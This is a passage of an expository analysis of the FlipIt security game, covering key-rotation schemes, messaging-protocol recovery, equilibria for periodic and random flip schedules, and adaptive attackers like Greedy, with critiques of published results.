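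Key-insulated schemes protect later periods too. Dodis and colleagues add a physically secure device that holds a master key and never decrypts anything. At the start of each period, the device sends the user's everyday computer a partial key. The computer combines this with its old key to get the new one, then erases the partial key and the old key. A thief who copies Wednesday's key can't compute Thursday's without the partial key from the device.

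Dodis and colleagues call a scheme (t, N)-key-insulated if it covers N periods and a thief who steals the keys for up to t of them learns nothing about messages from the rest. With daily keys for a year and t set to 10, someone who steals ten keys can read ten days of messages and none from the other 355. In the stronger version of the scheme, the master key alone doesn't let a thief read any messages, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever runs the device that stores it. But a thief who has both the master key and one daily key can compute at least all the later daily keys.

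Here each update is a flip, and old messages stay safe too. An intruder who stays on the everyday computer still gets every new key, including any he catches during an update, but he loses access once the user removes him and moves on to the next period. Franklin also describes intrusion-resilient schemes, in which the device's secrets also change. To get all the later keys, a thief must break into both the computer and the device before they next refresh their secrets, and even then earlier messages stay safe.

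Van Dijk and colleagues observe that all these schemes change keys at regular intervals, and suggest, based on FlipIt, that varying the intervals may help. The game helps a defender decide when to change keys next under a scheme whose cryptography determines what a theft exposes.

### Messages that heal

Messaging apps now change keys far more often than any manual schedule would allow. The Signal protocol, developed for the app of the same name and since adopted by other apps, protects the daily messages of billions of people. It uses "ratchets", procedures that keep producing new keys that can't be used to work out the old ones. The two phones also keep agreeing on fresh secrets as their users exchange messages, so a thief who copied one phone's keys can lose access later. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues gave the first formal definitions of this kind of recovery in *On post-compromise security*.

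Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues (2023), in *How fast do you heal?*, measure recovery in messages. In their example, someone copies the secrets on Alice's phone at a border while her friend Bob is the one sending messages. In the original Signal protocol, the thief can read everything until Alice has sent a message and Bob has replied, after which the conversation is safe again. In FlipIt's terms, the defenders flip whenever they take turns in the conversation, with almost no effort.

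This works only if the thief just listens. Blazy and colleagues explain that he can instead use the stolen secrets to place himself between the two phones, posing as Bob to Alice and as Alice to Bob. Against such an attacker, the conversation never becomes secure again, however often the keys change. New keys also don't protect old messages that the phone still stores in readable form.

Apple and Signal have since extended these protections to guard against attackers with quantum computers. MacRumors reported Apple's new protocol for iMessage, PQ3, in February 2024, and Signal added a third ratchet in 2025. Apple's *iMessage with PQ3* explains that changing keys throughout a conversation limits how much of it a single theft can expose, a benefit that FlipIt's score does not measure.

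### Counting what has leaked

Farhang and Grossklags change the scoring. In their game, FlipLeakage, the attacker takes over the resource gradually. He can observe the defender's clean-ups and starts a new attack right after each one. The attack takes a random length of time, and until it finishes, his income grows with the share of the resource he has taken. When it finishes, he gets a one-time reward for the messages he has already collected and can now decrypt, then a steady income from new messages until the next clean-up. The clean-up is imperfect and leaves him with a fraction α of what he held, which represents a foothold in the system or knowledge he can reuse.

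Suppose that the defender cleans up every ten weeks, the attacker needs four weeks to finish, and α is one half. His share then rises steadily from a half to the whole over the four weeks, which is worth as much as three weeks of full control. Let full control earn one point a week, the one-time reward be three points and the attack cost two. Over each ten-week period he makes

3 + 3 + 6 − 2 = 10 points

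or one point a week. FlipIt's clock would credit him only with the six weeks of complete control, less the cost of the attack, for a total of four points. The defender's share over the same ten weeks is worth just one week of full control, before she pays for the clean-up.

Farhang and Grossklags assume that the time the attacker needs follows an exponential distribution and that α is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. In one numerical example, he needs 3.3 units of time on average. If a clean-up costs the defender 0.2, her best plan is to do one every 0.87 units, and if it costs 0.4, every 1.47 units. At the higher costs they tried, from 0.7 up, every schedule loses her more than it gains, so she drops out. The attacker then moves once at the start and keeps the resource for good.

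The one-time reward counts the recorded messages only in the attacker's score. The defender's best interval between clean-ups therefore depends only on how much each clean-up subtracts from her score and how fast the attacker works. If she plays at all, her best schedule is the same whether he has recorded a year of her messages or none. The reward is also the same size however long the key has been in use, although an older key usually decrypts more messages. If the defender lost points for every message the attacker could read, she would have a reason to change keys more often.

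## Proofs about players who learn nothing during play

The owner of a decryption key has to play non-adaptively, on a timetable fixed in advance, and so does a thief who never tests his copy. Van Dijk and colleagues solved much of this case exactly. They worked out how often each player should flip and when an attacker should give up, and proved that evenly spaced flips do better than randomly spaced ones at the same rate.

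The proofs cover two kinds of strategy. In a periodic strategy, a player flips at equal intervals after a first flip at a random time. In a renewal strategy, the player draws each gap between flips independently from one fixed probability distribution.

### Two regular timetables

Suppose both players flip periodically and the defender flips at least as often as the attacker. Take any interval between two of her flips, which lasts 1/α0. The attacker flips at most once in it, because his own intervals are at least as long, and the chance that he does so is α1/α0. If she flips every 2 units of time and he flips every 5, for example, he flips in two out of five of her intervals. His flip is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average he then has control for half of it. His share of the time is therefore α1/(2α0), which is a fifth in the example, and the benefits are

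β0 = 1 − α1/(2α0) − k0α0

β1 = α1/(2α0) − k1α1

If the attacker flips more often, the roles swap. The defender's share is then α0/(2α1), and he has the rest.

The random start matters because an opponent who knew the exact times of a player's flips could flip just after each one and have control almost all the time. But it also makes the result of a single game depend on luck. If both players flip every 3 units, the gap between their flips never changes, so a defender whose attacker happens to flip right after her will have control for almost none of the game. The formulas give the average over all possible starts. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a player can get this average in every game by drawing a new random start at the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th flip and so on. The redraws become too rare to affect the flip rate, but they never stop, so good and bad luck even out.

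### The best reply to a known rate

Suppose a flip costs the defender 1 and the attacker flips every 8 units. As long as she flips less often than he does, every one of her flips is a takeover, and she keeps control until his next flip, 4 units later on average. Each flip gains her 4 and costs her 1, so she should flip more. Once she flips more often than he does, she wastes some of her flips, and speeding up gains her less and less. Her benefit is highest where the gain from a slightly higher rate just matches the extra cost, at

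α0 = √(α1/(2k0))

Here that is √(1/16), or one flip every 4 units. She then has control for three quarters of the time and nets 0.5.

If he flips every 1.5 units, a flip gives her control for 0.75 units on average, which is less than it costs, so her best reply is never to flip. The threshold is α1 = 1/(2k0), or one flip every 2 units in this example. When he flips at that rate, each of her flips gains her exactly as much as it costs, so her net benefit is zero however often she flips, up to his rate.

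The attacker's best reply has the same form. He should flip at the rate √(α0/(2k1)) if the defender's rate α0 is below 1/(2k1), and not flip at all if it is above. So each player should flip faster as the opponent speeds up, until the opponent's rate passes a threshold, and then stop.

### Where the two replies meet

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's rate is a best reply to the other's. Van Dijk and colleagues found the following equilibria for the periodic game.

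| | k0 < k1 | k0 = k1 | k0 > k1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's flip rate | 1/(2k1) | 1/(2k0) | k1/(2k0²) |
| Attacker's flip rate | k0/(2k1²) | 1/(2k0) | 1/(2k0) |
| Attacker's share of time | k0/(2k1) | 1/2 | 1 − k1/(2k0) |
| Defender's benefit | 1 − k0/k1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker's benefit | 0 | 0 | 1 − k1/k0 |

In the paper's example, a flip costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5. The defender flips at a rate of 1/3, or once every 3 units of time, and the attacker at 2/9, or once every 4.5. The attacker has control 1/3 of the time but spends 1.5 × 2/9 = 1/3 on flips, so he nets zero. The defender has control 2/3 of the time and spends 1/3 on flips, so she nets 1/3.

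An attacker who nets zero can still harm the owner. This one has the key for one day in three. His benefit measures whether stealing it was worthwhile for him, not how much the owner lost.

The defender's rate in this equilibrium doesn't depend on her own flip cost. If she halves that cost, she still flips every 3 units, while the attacker slows from one flip every 4.5 units to one every 9. This is because both rates must be best replies. At the lower cost, she would want to flip faster against the attacker's old rate, and 1/3 is her best reply only if he flips half as often. His share of the time falls to a sixth and her benefit rises to 2/3. She would get the same benefit if his flip cost doubled instead, because the benefits depend only on the ratio of the two costs.

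Jiao and colleagues write the defender's equilibrium benefit in terms of this ratio and conclude that only a defender who flips faster than the attacker can gain anything. This is true in equilibrium, but it could mislead a defender into thinking that speed earns the benefit. In Rivest's table of slow and fast players, a defender who flips half as often as the attacker still nets 0.15, because neither player is flipping at an equilibrium rate. In equilibrium, having the lower flip cost gives a player both the higher rate and the positive benefit.

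### Why the player with the dearer flip nets zero

The slower player never flips while already in control, because the opponent has always flipped since the slower player's last flip. Each of the slower player's flips gives control for half of the opponent's interval on average, so the slower player's benefit is the number of flips per unit of time multiplied by a fixed profit per flip. In the example, the defender's interval is 3 units, so each of the attacker's flips gains 1.5 units of control on average and costs 1.5.

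This profit must be zero in equilibrium. If each flip made a profit, the slower player would gain by flipping faster, until no longer the slower one. If each flip made a loss, the slower player would stop flipping. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2023), a later analysis of the game, also attributes the slower player's indifference to the success of all that player's flips.

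It remains to show that the slower player has the more expensive flip. The faster player wastes some flips, so an extra flip gains that player less than it would gain the slower one. The faster player's gain is the slower player's gain multiplied by the ratio of the slower rate to the faster. In equilibrium, each player's extra flip gains exactly what it costs. The faster player's flip is therefore cheaper, and the ratio of the lower cost to the higher equals the ratio of the slower rate to the faster. For example, if one player's flip costs two thirds as much as the other's, the player with the more expensive flip makes two thirds as many flips as the other.

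Both players therefore spend the same amount on flips, which in the example is a third of a point each per unit of time. The closer their costs are, the more they spend. When the costs are equal, each player controls the resource half the time and spends half a point per unit of time on flips, so neither gains anything from a resource worth one point per unit of time. This is Rivest's Prisoner's Dilemma again, except that the players can choose any rate and they compete until neither has any net gain.

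It isn't obvious that real players would find these rates. The attacker in the example nets zero at every rate from 0 up to 1/3, so he has no reason to prefer 2/9, yet 1/3 is the defender's best reply only if he chooses it. Players who adjust to each other may not reach these rates either. Suppose the defender starts with one flip every 4 units. The attacker's best reply is one flip about every 3.5 units. The defender's best reply to that is one about every 2.6, at which point the attacker drops out. She then has no reason to go on flipping, and once she stops, he needs only a single flip to keep the key for good.

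### Driving the attacker out

Against a defender who flips periodically, an attacker can't do better than the following calculation allows. Since her start is random and he learns nothing, any moment he picks is equally likely to fall anywhere in one of her intervals. On average, half an interval remains until her next flip, so he can gain at most 1/(2α0) units of control from each of his own flips. If that is less than k1, he loses on every flip. The defender therefore drives him out if

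α0 > 1/(2k1)

or, put differently, if her interval is shorter than twice his flip cost. When his flip costs 1.5, she has to flip more often than once every 3 units.

The argument holds against any timetable the attacker could draw up in advance, so van Dijk and colleagues could state it for every non-adaptive attacker and not just for periodic ones. But it requires that he learn nothing during play. An attacker who discovers the defender's timetable can flip right after her and control the resource until her next flip, so she has to flip faster still to make him give up.

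Van Dijk and colleagues write in their introduction that a defender benefits from this approach only if her flips cost significantly less than the attacker's. Their formulas give a weaker condition when the attacker learns nothing. Driving him out costs her k0/(2k1) per unit of time, so her benefit is positive whenever her flip costs less than twice as much as his.

In the example's equilibrium, the defender flips at exactly the rate above which the attacker would leave, but she doesn't drive him out. If she flipped slightly faster and he left, she would have no one to defend against, and her best reply would be to stop. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* makes the same point about systems that rapid defence has made "perfectly secure": the defence is expensive, and vigilance is likely to lapse when no attacks come. The attacker will stay away only if he knows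 that she will keep flipping after he has gone.

### Announcing a rate in advance

Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also work out what a defender gains by announcing a rate she can't go back on. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the defender as the leader and the attacker as the follower.

Suppose a flip costs the defender 1 and the attacker 1.5, and the defender announces a rate just above 1/3. The attacker drops out, and she has control all the time at a cost of about 1/3. Her benefit approaches 2/3, double her benefit in the equilibrium without an announcement. She flips only slightly more often than in that equilibrium, so the whole gain comes from the third of the time that the attacker controlled there. She can't reach exactly 2/3, because at a rate of exactly 1/3 the attacker does equally well whether or not he plays, and if he plays, her benefit could be as low as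 1/6.

This is not always her best option. When the attacker's flips are very cheap, she would have to flip so often to drive him out that it would cost her more than the resource is worth. She can then announce a low rate and put up with him. He replies at the rate √(α0/(2k1)), which is higher than hers, so she has control for a share √(α0k1/2) of the time. After subtracting her flips, she does best at

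α0 = k1/(8k0²)

where she nets k1/(8k0). Driving him out nets her almost 1 − k0/(2k1). The two are equal when k1 = (4 − √12)k0, or about 0.54k0. So she should tolerate the attacker if his flip costs less than about 54 percent of hers, and drive him out otherwise.

The table compares the two games when the defender's flip costs 1. In each pair of benefits, the defender's comes first.

| Attacker's flip cost | Benefits in equilibrium | Defender's rate | Benefits if she announces | Rate she announces |
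|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.375, 0 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.33, 0 | 0.33 | 0.67, 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0 | 0.17 | 0.83, 0 | 0.17 |

(In all rows but the top one, she has to flip very slightly more often than the table shows and nets very slightly less.)

In every row, the defender gains by announcing her flip rate. In the top row, she commits to flipping a quarter as often as in equilibrium. The attacker responds by halving his own equilibrium rate, and both are better off. In the row below, she commits to a rate that would be too high to be worthwhile if he kept playing, so he drops out.

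A real defender would have trouble carrying this out, because the threshold depends on the attacker's flip cost, which she can only guess. Suppose she believes the cost is 1.5 and announces a rate just above 1/3, but the cost is really 1.2. The attacker can still profit by flipping every 2.7 units, slightly more often than she does, and her benefit is about 0.11 instead of 0.67. If she instead believes the cost is 1.2 when it is 1.5, she flips more often than she needs to, but he stays out and she still nets 0.58. When she is unsure, it is much safer to assume a low flip cost.

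The announcement is also hard to make binding. A company could publish its rotation policy, but once it thinks nobody is attacking, it will be tempted to skip a rotation to save money, and a thief who expects this has no reason to leave.

### Why even spacing beats random spacing

So far both players have flipped at equal intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that if the attacker learns nothing during play, this periodic strategy is the defender's best among all renewal strategies with a given flip rate, so she gains nothing by varying the intervals unpredictably.

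Suppose the defender flips once per unit of time on average, and a coin toss decides whether each gap is half a unit or one and a half. Half of the gaps are long, but they take up three quarters of the time. An attacker who flips at a moment unrelated to her schedule therefore lands in a long gap three times out of four. He then has control for 0.75 units on average until her next flip, compared with 0.25 if he lands in a short gap, which makes 0.625 overall. If all her gaps were one unit long, he would get 0.5. (People who wait for irregular buses know this effect. They are more likely to turn up during one of the long gaps, so they wait longer than half the average gap.)

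With an exponential strategy, in which the defender flips with a constant chance per unit of time, the effect is stronger. If her rate is 1, the average time until her next flip is a full unit, however long it has been since her last one. Suppose the attacker flips periodically, every 4 units. Against a periodic defender he has control for half a unit out of every four, or 12.5 percent of the time. Against an exponential defender his share is

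(1 − e⁻⁴)/4

or about 24.5 percent. It falls slightly short of 25 percent because she sometimes takes more than 4 units to flip, and by then he has flipped again. She pays for the same number of flips in both cases and loses control for almost twice as long.

The attacker should space his flips evenly too. The table shows the share of time he is in control for each combination, when he flips once every 4 units on average and the defender flips once per unit.

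| | Attacker periodic | Attacker exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Defender periodic | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Defender exponential | 24.5% | 20.0% |

The attacker and the defender each control the key for a larger share of the time if they play periodically, whatever strategy the other uses.

The general proof uses the time since each player last flipped. The defender is in control if she flipped more recently than the attacker, so she wants the time since her last flip to be as short as possible, but her flip rate α0 limits how short it can be. Whatever the distribution of her gaps between flips, the probability density of this time is α0 at zero and never rises after that, because only gaps longer than a given time can produce it. Since the total probability is 1, the times are shortest when the density stays at α0 until time 1/α0 and then drops to zero, which is the density for a periodic strategy.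 Any other renewal strategy with the same rate moves some of the probability to longer times, and a longer time never helps her against an opponent whose flips are independent of hers.

Van Dijk and colleagues call the periodic strategy strongly dominant at its rate, which they define as doing strictly better than every alternative against every opponent in the class. The claim is slightly too strong, because some alternatives tie. If the defender flips every unit and the attacker draws his gaps at random between 3 and 5 units, every attacker flip is still a takeover and the attacker still gets 12.5 percent. A player whose gaps are all longer than the opponent's longest gap gains nothing from spacing them evenly. The periodic strategy is never worse, though, and random gaps considerably hurt the faster player.

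Because of this result, players can ignore random renewal strategies when deciding how often to flip, although the result does not determine the best rate. If either player could gain by switching from the periodic equilibrium to a random renewal strategy, that player would gain at least as much by switching to the periodic strategy with the same rate, which the equilibrium rules out. The rates in the equilibrium table therefore remain an equilibrium when the players may also use renewal strategies.

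This result supports rotating keys on a regular schedule. If a company can afford twelve rotations a year and thieves can't learn the schedule, it should spread them evenly. Varying the intervals, which van Dijk and colleagues suggest might benefit key-changing schemes, makes sense only against thieves who do learn the schedule.

### How far the proofs reach

The comparison of even and random spacing covers only periodic and renewal strategies. It excludes renewal strategies whose gaps are all multiples of a single unit, such as the coin-toss schedule above. Two players with such schedules could stay in step forever, so their flips need not be spread evenly relative to each other. The waiting times in the coin-toss example are still correct for an attacker who flips periodically from a random start.

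Many timetables are neither periodic nor renewal. A defender could alternate between busy and quiet weeks, or flip more and more often over time. Van Dijk and colleagues left open whether periodic strategies are still dominant when players may use any non-adaptive timetable. If these include timetables with exact, fixed flip times, no strategy can be dominant. Against an attacker who flips at times 1, 2, 3 and so on, a defender does best by flipping a moment after each whole number, but that timetable would do very badly against an attacker who flips a moment later still.

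The periodic equilibrium is more robust than the dominance result. Consider a defender facing a periodic attacker with a random start. While the gaps between her moves are shorter than his, doubling a gap quadruples the time he can expect to control within it. Once her gap is longer than his, each extra unit she waits adds a full unit to his time. Making her gaps uneven therefore never saves her more time in the short gaps than it loses her in the long ones, whatever rule produces them. The same reasoning applies to the attacker, so neither player can gain by switching from the equilibrium to another non-adaptive schedule. This does not rule out other equilibria. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, the original paper fully analyses equilibria only for the case where both players are periodic.

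Van Dijk and colleagues showed that even spacing still wins if the players know each other's flip rates, because an opponent who knows only the rate can't react to the spacing. The proof no longer applies if the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy, because he may then flip at one rate against even gaps and at another against random ones. In discussing their simulations, they report that exponential play beats periodic play against such an attacker whenever his flip costs less than twice the defender's. That can't be right, given their own results on announced rates. When both flips cost the same, a defender who announces a periodic strategy nets almost 0.5, while the best exponential strategy in their simulations nets about 0.13.

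The proofs also depend on scoring the game by a long-run average, which the start of the game does not affect. In *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019) let the value of the resource and the cost of flips shrink at a constant rate over time, and found that periodic strategies are not necessarily optimal. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* shows that if the resource's value shrinks so slowly that its total over all time is infinite, the game is strategically the same as without discounting. If the total is finite, periodic strategies no longer dominate renewal strategies. The counterexample is a defender who flips almost periodically but is less likely to flip early on. She starts the game in control, when the resource is worth most, and an early flip would probably be wasted.

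## Proofs and simulations for an attacker who learns from each flip

A last-move attacker learns, each time he flips, exactly when the defender last flipped. Against a periodic defender, he needs only one flip to predict all her later ones. Suppose she flips every 10 units of time, and his first flip reveals that she last flipped 3 units ago. He can work out that she will flip again in 7 units, in 17, in 27 and so on. From then on he flips just after each of her flips and has control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that his benefit is then 1 − k1α0 and hers is −k0α0. If every flip costs 5, he nets 0.5 and she nets −0.5, so she would do better never to flip.

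The defender's random start no longer protects her, because the attacker's first flip reveals it. Drawing a new random start from time to time doesn't help either, since he learns the new timetable at his next flip.

She can still drive him out by flipping faster. Each of his flips gives him control for at most one of her intervals, which last 1/α0. He therefore loses on every flip if

α0 > 1/k1

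This is twice the rate that drives out an attacker who learns nothing, because the last-move attacker holds the resource for the whole interval between her flips instead of half of it on average. When her flip costs 1 and his costs 1.5, she must flip every 1.5 units instead of every 3, and her benefit falls from about 2/3 to 1/3. In general her benefit is 1 − k0/k1, so she gains from driving him out only if her flip costs less than his.

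Seeing the defender's whole history would not help the attacker further if she uses a renewal strategy, because each gap between her flips is independent of the earlier ones. The results below therefore also hold for an attacker with full-history feedback. They do not cover a defender whose gaps depend on one another. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* considers a defender who switches between two gap lengths with probabilities that depend on the last gap. An attacker who observes that gap should generally take it into account when deciding whether to attack.

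### Flips that nobody can predict

Suppose the defender rolls a die every minute and replaces the key whenever she rolls a six. Knowing when she last replaced it doesn't help a thief predict when she will replace it next. The exponential strategy is the continuous version of this. If she flips at rate λ, the chance that she makes no flip in the next x units of time is e^(−λx), however long it has been since her last one.

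After each of his flips, the attacker is therefore in the same position whatever the feedback was. He has control, and the defender's next flip is 1/λ away on average. If waiting δ units was his best choice last time, it is his best choice again, so he flips periodically. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an exponential defender, the best periodic strategy does better than any other strategy available to an attacker with last-move feedback, unless she flips so fast that he should drop out. This result is hard to reconcile with one of the lessons they draw from the game, that any amount of feedback benefits a player, because here the feedback doesn't help him predict her next flip.

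Feedback does help him estimate λ, which he needs to choose δ. The day after Rivest's talk, Schmidt-Nielsen (2011), in *FlipIt and the Cramér-Rao Bound*, considered how fast he could learn it. The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. After he has observed n gaps between her flips, the standard error of such an estimate is at least λ/√n, or 20 percent of the true rate after 25 gaps and 10 percent after 100. In an endless game this delay does not lower his average score. In a short one he has to balance wasted flips against wasted time, since flipping too fast loses points and also yields less information.

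Schmidt-Nielsen suspected that exponential play gives an adaptive attacker less information than any other non-adaptive defence, but offered no proof. Even if he was right, the schedule that reveals the least need not give the defender the highest benefit.

### Choosing a random rate

How often the attacker should flip depends on z = λδ, the average number of times she flips between two of his flips. He has control for a share (1 − e^(−z))/z of the time, and his benefit is highest when

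(1 + z)e^(−z) = 1 − λk1

The left side is the chance that she flips at most once between two of his flips, so he should wait until the chance of two or more flips reaches λk1. If λ is 1/k1 or more, no wait is long enough. Even an attacker who always found her in control would gain only 1/λ units per flip, which is no more than the flip's cost, k1, so he drops out.

A defender who knows how he will respond can work out her own benefit at each rate:

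β0 = 1 − (1 − e^(−z))/z − (k0/k1)(1 − (1 + z)e^(−z))

Setting the slope of this to zero gives

k0/k1 = (e^z − 1 − z)/z³

Her rate is then λ = (1 − (1 + z)e^(−z))/k1, and his period is z/λ.

When k0 = k1 = 5, the equation for z has two solutions, about 0.622 and 4.69. Van Dijk and colleagues' theorem refers to "the unique solution", but their proof allows for both. The smaller one maximizes the defender's benefit. At the larger one, her benefit is about −0.16, the lowest it gets at any flip rate of hers at which the attacker still plays.

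With z = 0.622, she flips at a rate of about 0.0258, or once every 39 units of time on average, and he flips every 24. She has control about 25.5 percent of the time and spends 0.129 per unit of time on flips, which leaves her a net 0.126. He has control the other 74.5 percent of the time and spends 0.208, which leaves him 0.537. More than half of his flips are wasted because she has not flipped since his last one.

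She doesn't need to announce this rate, since he can learn it by playing, but she does need to stick to it. While he flips every 24 units, she could raise her benefit to about 0.36 by flipping periodically, every 15.5 units, but once he noticed, he would start flipping just after her.

### When to put up with him

If a flip costs both players the same, the defender would gain nothing on net by flipping fast enough to drive the attacker out, so she should accept a net benefit of 0.126 and leave him in control most of the time. Her best choice changes as his flips become more expensive relative to hers.

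| Her flip cost as a share of his (k0/k1) | Her benefit if she tolerates him | Her benefit if she drives him out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.149 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.159 | 0.20 |

Van Dijk and colleagues put the switch at k0 = 0.854·k1, but they rounded z to 0.77, and without rounding the figure is about 0.851. Her benefit is the same on both sides of the switch, but her flip rate jumps more than fivefold, from about 0.18/k1 to 1/k1, and his benefit drops from 0.46 to zero. A defender near this cost ratio could easily choose the wrong plan, because she can only guess his cost per flip. If she overestimates it, she may adopt the fast schedule and still face an attacker.

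An attacker who knows the defender's strategy but learns nothing during the game responds to exponential play exactly as the last-move attacker does, so at equal costs the defender again nets 0.126. Van Dijk and colleagues mistakenly remark that exponential play beats periodic play against such an attacker. The mistake may come from a step in their proof about announced rates. For k1 below 2k0, they first calculate that a periodic defender who tolerates the attacker can get at most k1/(8k0), and only later compare this with driving him out. If they plotted only the first value, periodic play would appear to net 0.125 at equal costs, just below the 0.126 from exponential play. By their own theorems, exponential play is better only when the attacker's flip costs less than about 54 percent of the defender's, and then by roughly 0.0001.

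### Waiting before the random part

Under exponential play, the defender sometimes flips twice in quick succession, and the second flip is rarely worth its cost. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore tried a delayed-exponential strategy, in which she waits a fixed time Δ after each flip and then a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λ′.

The attacker's best response is similar to before. If he flips during her fixed wait, he knows she can't flip until it ends, so he waits out the rest of it plus another δ′ units. If he flips after her fixed wait has ended, he waits only δ′. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that this is his best strategy but had no formula for δ′ or for the players' benefits, so they simulated the game in Python.

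Each simulated game lasted 100,000 whole time steps, and the result for each pair of strategies was the average of ten games. The defender's flip cost was 5 in nearly every case, while the attacker's varied. The search covered fixed waits from 0 to 50 and values of λ′ from 0.01 to 0.2, and looked for the attacker's best δ′ for each combination. The delayed strategy raised the defender's benefit by 15 to 140 percent over the best exponential strategy. The table shows two of the nine cost ratios.

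| | k1/k0 = 1 | k1/k0 = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential: average gap | 39 | 6.25 |
| Exponential: benefits (defender, attacker) | 0.126, 0.537 | 0.20, 0 |
| Delayed: fixed wait + average random wait | 4 + 22.2 | 4 + 5.6 |
| Delayed: benefits (defender, attacker) | 0.156, 0.419 | 0.475, 0 |

At equal costs, the fixed wait led the defender to flip more often, about once every 26 units instead of every 39, and the attacker's benefit fell. Van Dijk and colleagues had expected the wait to make both players flip less and so leave both better off.

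The larger gain, at a ratio of 1.25, comes from spacing the defender's flips more evenly. An attacker who flips at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, so for the same average gap, uneven gaps give him more time in control. With exponential gaps averaging 6.25 units, he has an average of 6.25 units until her next flip. The delayed gaps average 9.6 units but are more even, so he has only about 6.4. She can therefore flip a third less often and give him hardly any more control per flip.

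This result is fragile, however, because the attacker's flip costs 6.25, slightly less than the 6.4 units it gains him. In continuous time he could therefore profit by flipping about every 33 units. He would net only 0.004, but he would have control for almost a fifth of the time, and her benefit would fall from 0.475 to about 0.28. In whole time steps a flip can be worth half a step less to him, which would explain why the simulated attacker stopped flipping. She can make flipping unprofitable for him in continuous time too by shortening the average random wait from 5.6 to 5.3 units, which lowers her benefit only slightly, to 0.46.

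The 23 percent gain at equal costs is less certain because the defender's benefit changes noticeably over a range of waits, around the attacker's best one, that are almost equally good for him. Against his exact best response in continuous time, the schedule in the table gives her a net benefit of about 0.137, not 0.156.

The search also missed much better schedules at equal costs. Because λ′ was limited to 0.2, the random wait averaged at least 5 units. By flipping rarely, the attacker could always gain an average of at least 5 units of control per flip, enough to cover the flip's cost of 5. No schedule in this range with a fixed wait could therefore drive him out. If the defender instead waits 5 units and then a random time averaging 2.5, each of the attacker's flips gains him at most about 4.3 units of control on average, however he times them, so he drops out. The defender flips every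 7.5 units on average and nets 1/3, more than twice the best result in the simulation.

The same method works at any cost level. If the defender's fixed wait equals the attacker's flip cost and her random wait averages half that cost, he drops out and she nets 1 − 2k0/(3k1). The next table compares four defences when every flip costs 5.

| Defence | Benefit if he knows her strategy but gets no feedback | Benefit against a last-move attacker |
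|---|---|---|
| Periodic, just under every 10 units | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Periodic, just under every 5 units | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, every 39 units on average | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fixed wait of 5, then 2.5 on average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The slow periodic schedule is best if she is sure that he can't learn when she flips, and by far the worst if she is wrong. The partly random schedule gives up a third of that benefit to protect her if he can learn. There is also a limit to what any better schedule could add. An attacker who flips at random moments gains at least half of her average gap per flip, so no schedule that he can't influence will drive him out at a rate below 1/(2k1). At equal costs, a defender who drives him out with such a schedule can't net more than 0.5.

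The defender also can't slow down once the attacker has stopped flipping. He no longer gets feedback, so he won't notice straight away if she does, but he can find out at any time by flipping once.

Van Dijk and colleagues left open which renewal strategy is best against a last-move attacker. In *Extending the analysis of the FlipIt game*, a 2013 master's thesis supervised by Rivest, Rossides tried a different renewal strategy, called biperiodic, against adaptive and non-adaptive attackers.

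### An attacker who looks one flip ahead

So far the attacker's best reply has had a simple form. For most other renewal defences nobody had a formula for it, so van Dijk and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb called Greedy. It assumes that he knows the exact probability distribution of her gaps. At each flip he does the following:

1. He uses the feedback to work out how likely she is to flip at each moment from now on.
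2. For every possible wait, he calculates how much control he can expect before his next flip, subtracts the cost of that flip, and divides by the length of the wait.
3. He chooses the wait with the highest score, or stops playing if every score is negative.

Against an exponential defender, the score Greedy gives each wait equals the long-run benefit of flipping periodically at that interval, so Greedy finds the best strategy. Against other defences it can perform very badly, because it counts only what happens before the next flip.

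Suppose the defender flips every 20 units of time and the attacker's flip costs 5. If his first flip comes 17 units after hers, he can expect only 3 more units of control, less than the cost of another flip, so every score is negative and he gives up. This happens when his first flip falls in the last 5 units of her interval, a one in four chance. If he had instead kept flipping just after each of her flips, he could have netted 0.75 per unit of time. Van Dijk and colleagues found that planning two flips ahead solves the problem against a periodic defender.

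Small random variations in her gaps make matters worse for him. Suppose each gap is equally likely to be any length between 18 and 22 units. If he learns that she flipped 1 unit ago, under Greedy he flips again about 19.1 units after her flip. There is only a 28 percent chance that she has flipped again by then. If she hasn't, she must do so within 2.9 units, and he gives up because he can't expect 5 more units of control. (Under van Dijk and colleagues' formula for this case, he would wait another 5.5 units. Their proof contains an error here, because every possible wait has a negative score under Greedy's own rule.) An attacker who flipped 22 units after her last known flip would have control 90 percent of the time and net about 0.65.

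Van Dijk and colleagues give their own counterexample with far more uneven gaps. The defender's gaps last 1,000 units with probability 0.99 and 1 unit with probability 0.01, and every flip costs 5. An attacker who has just flipped after her could flip again 1 unit later, in case this is one of the short gaps. If he follows Greedy, he waits until the 1,000-unit mark instead, because a flip that costs 5 can't recover its cost within 1 unit. But if the gap was short, she will have control for the 999 units in between. At a probability of 0.01, that is an expected loss of about 10 units, twice the cost of the extra flip.

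An attacker who makes the extra flip has control almost all the time and nets about 0.990. One who skips it but otherwise keeps flipping nets about 0.985. But an attacker who followed Greedy exactly would have a long-run benefit of zero. After the first short gap, he would learn from his flip at the 1,000-unit mark that her next flip was due in 1 unit, and he would give up for good.

In 2019, Oakley and Oprea still knew of no other adaptive strategy against renewal defenders in general. Researchers have since compared learning programs with Greedy. *PoolFlip* (2025), which presents a training environment for such programs, also notes that Greedy is not always optimal.
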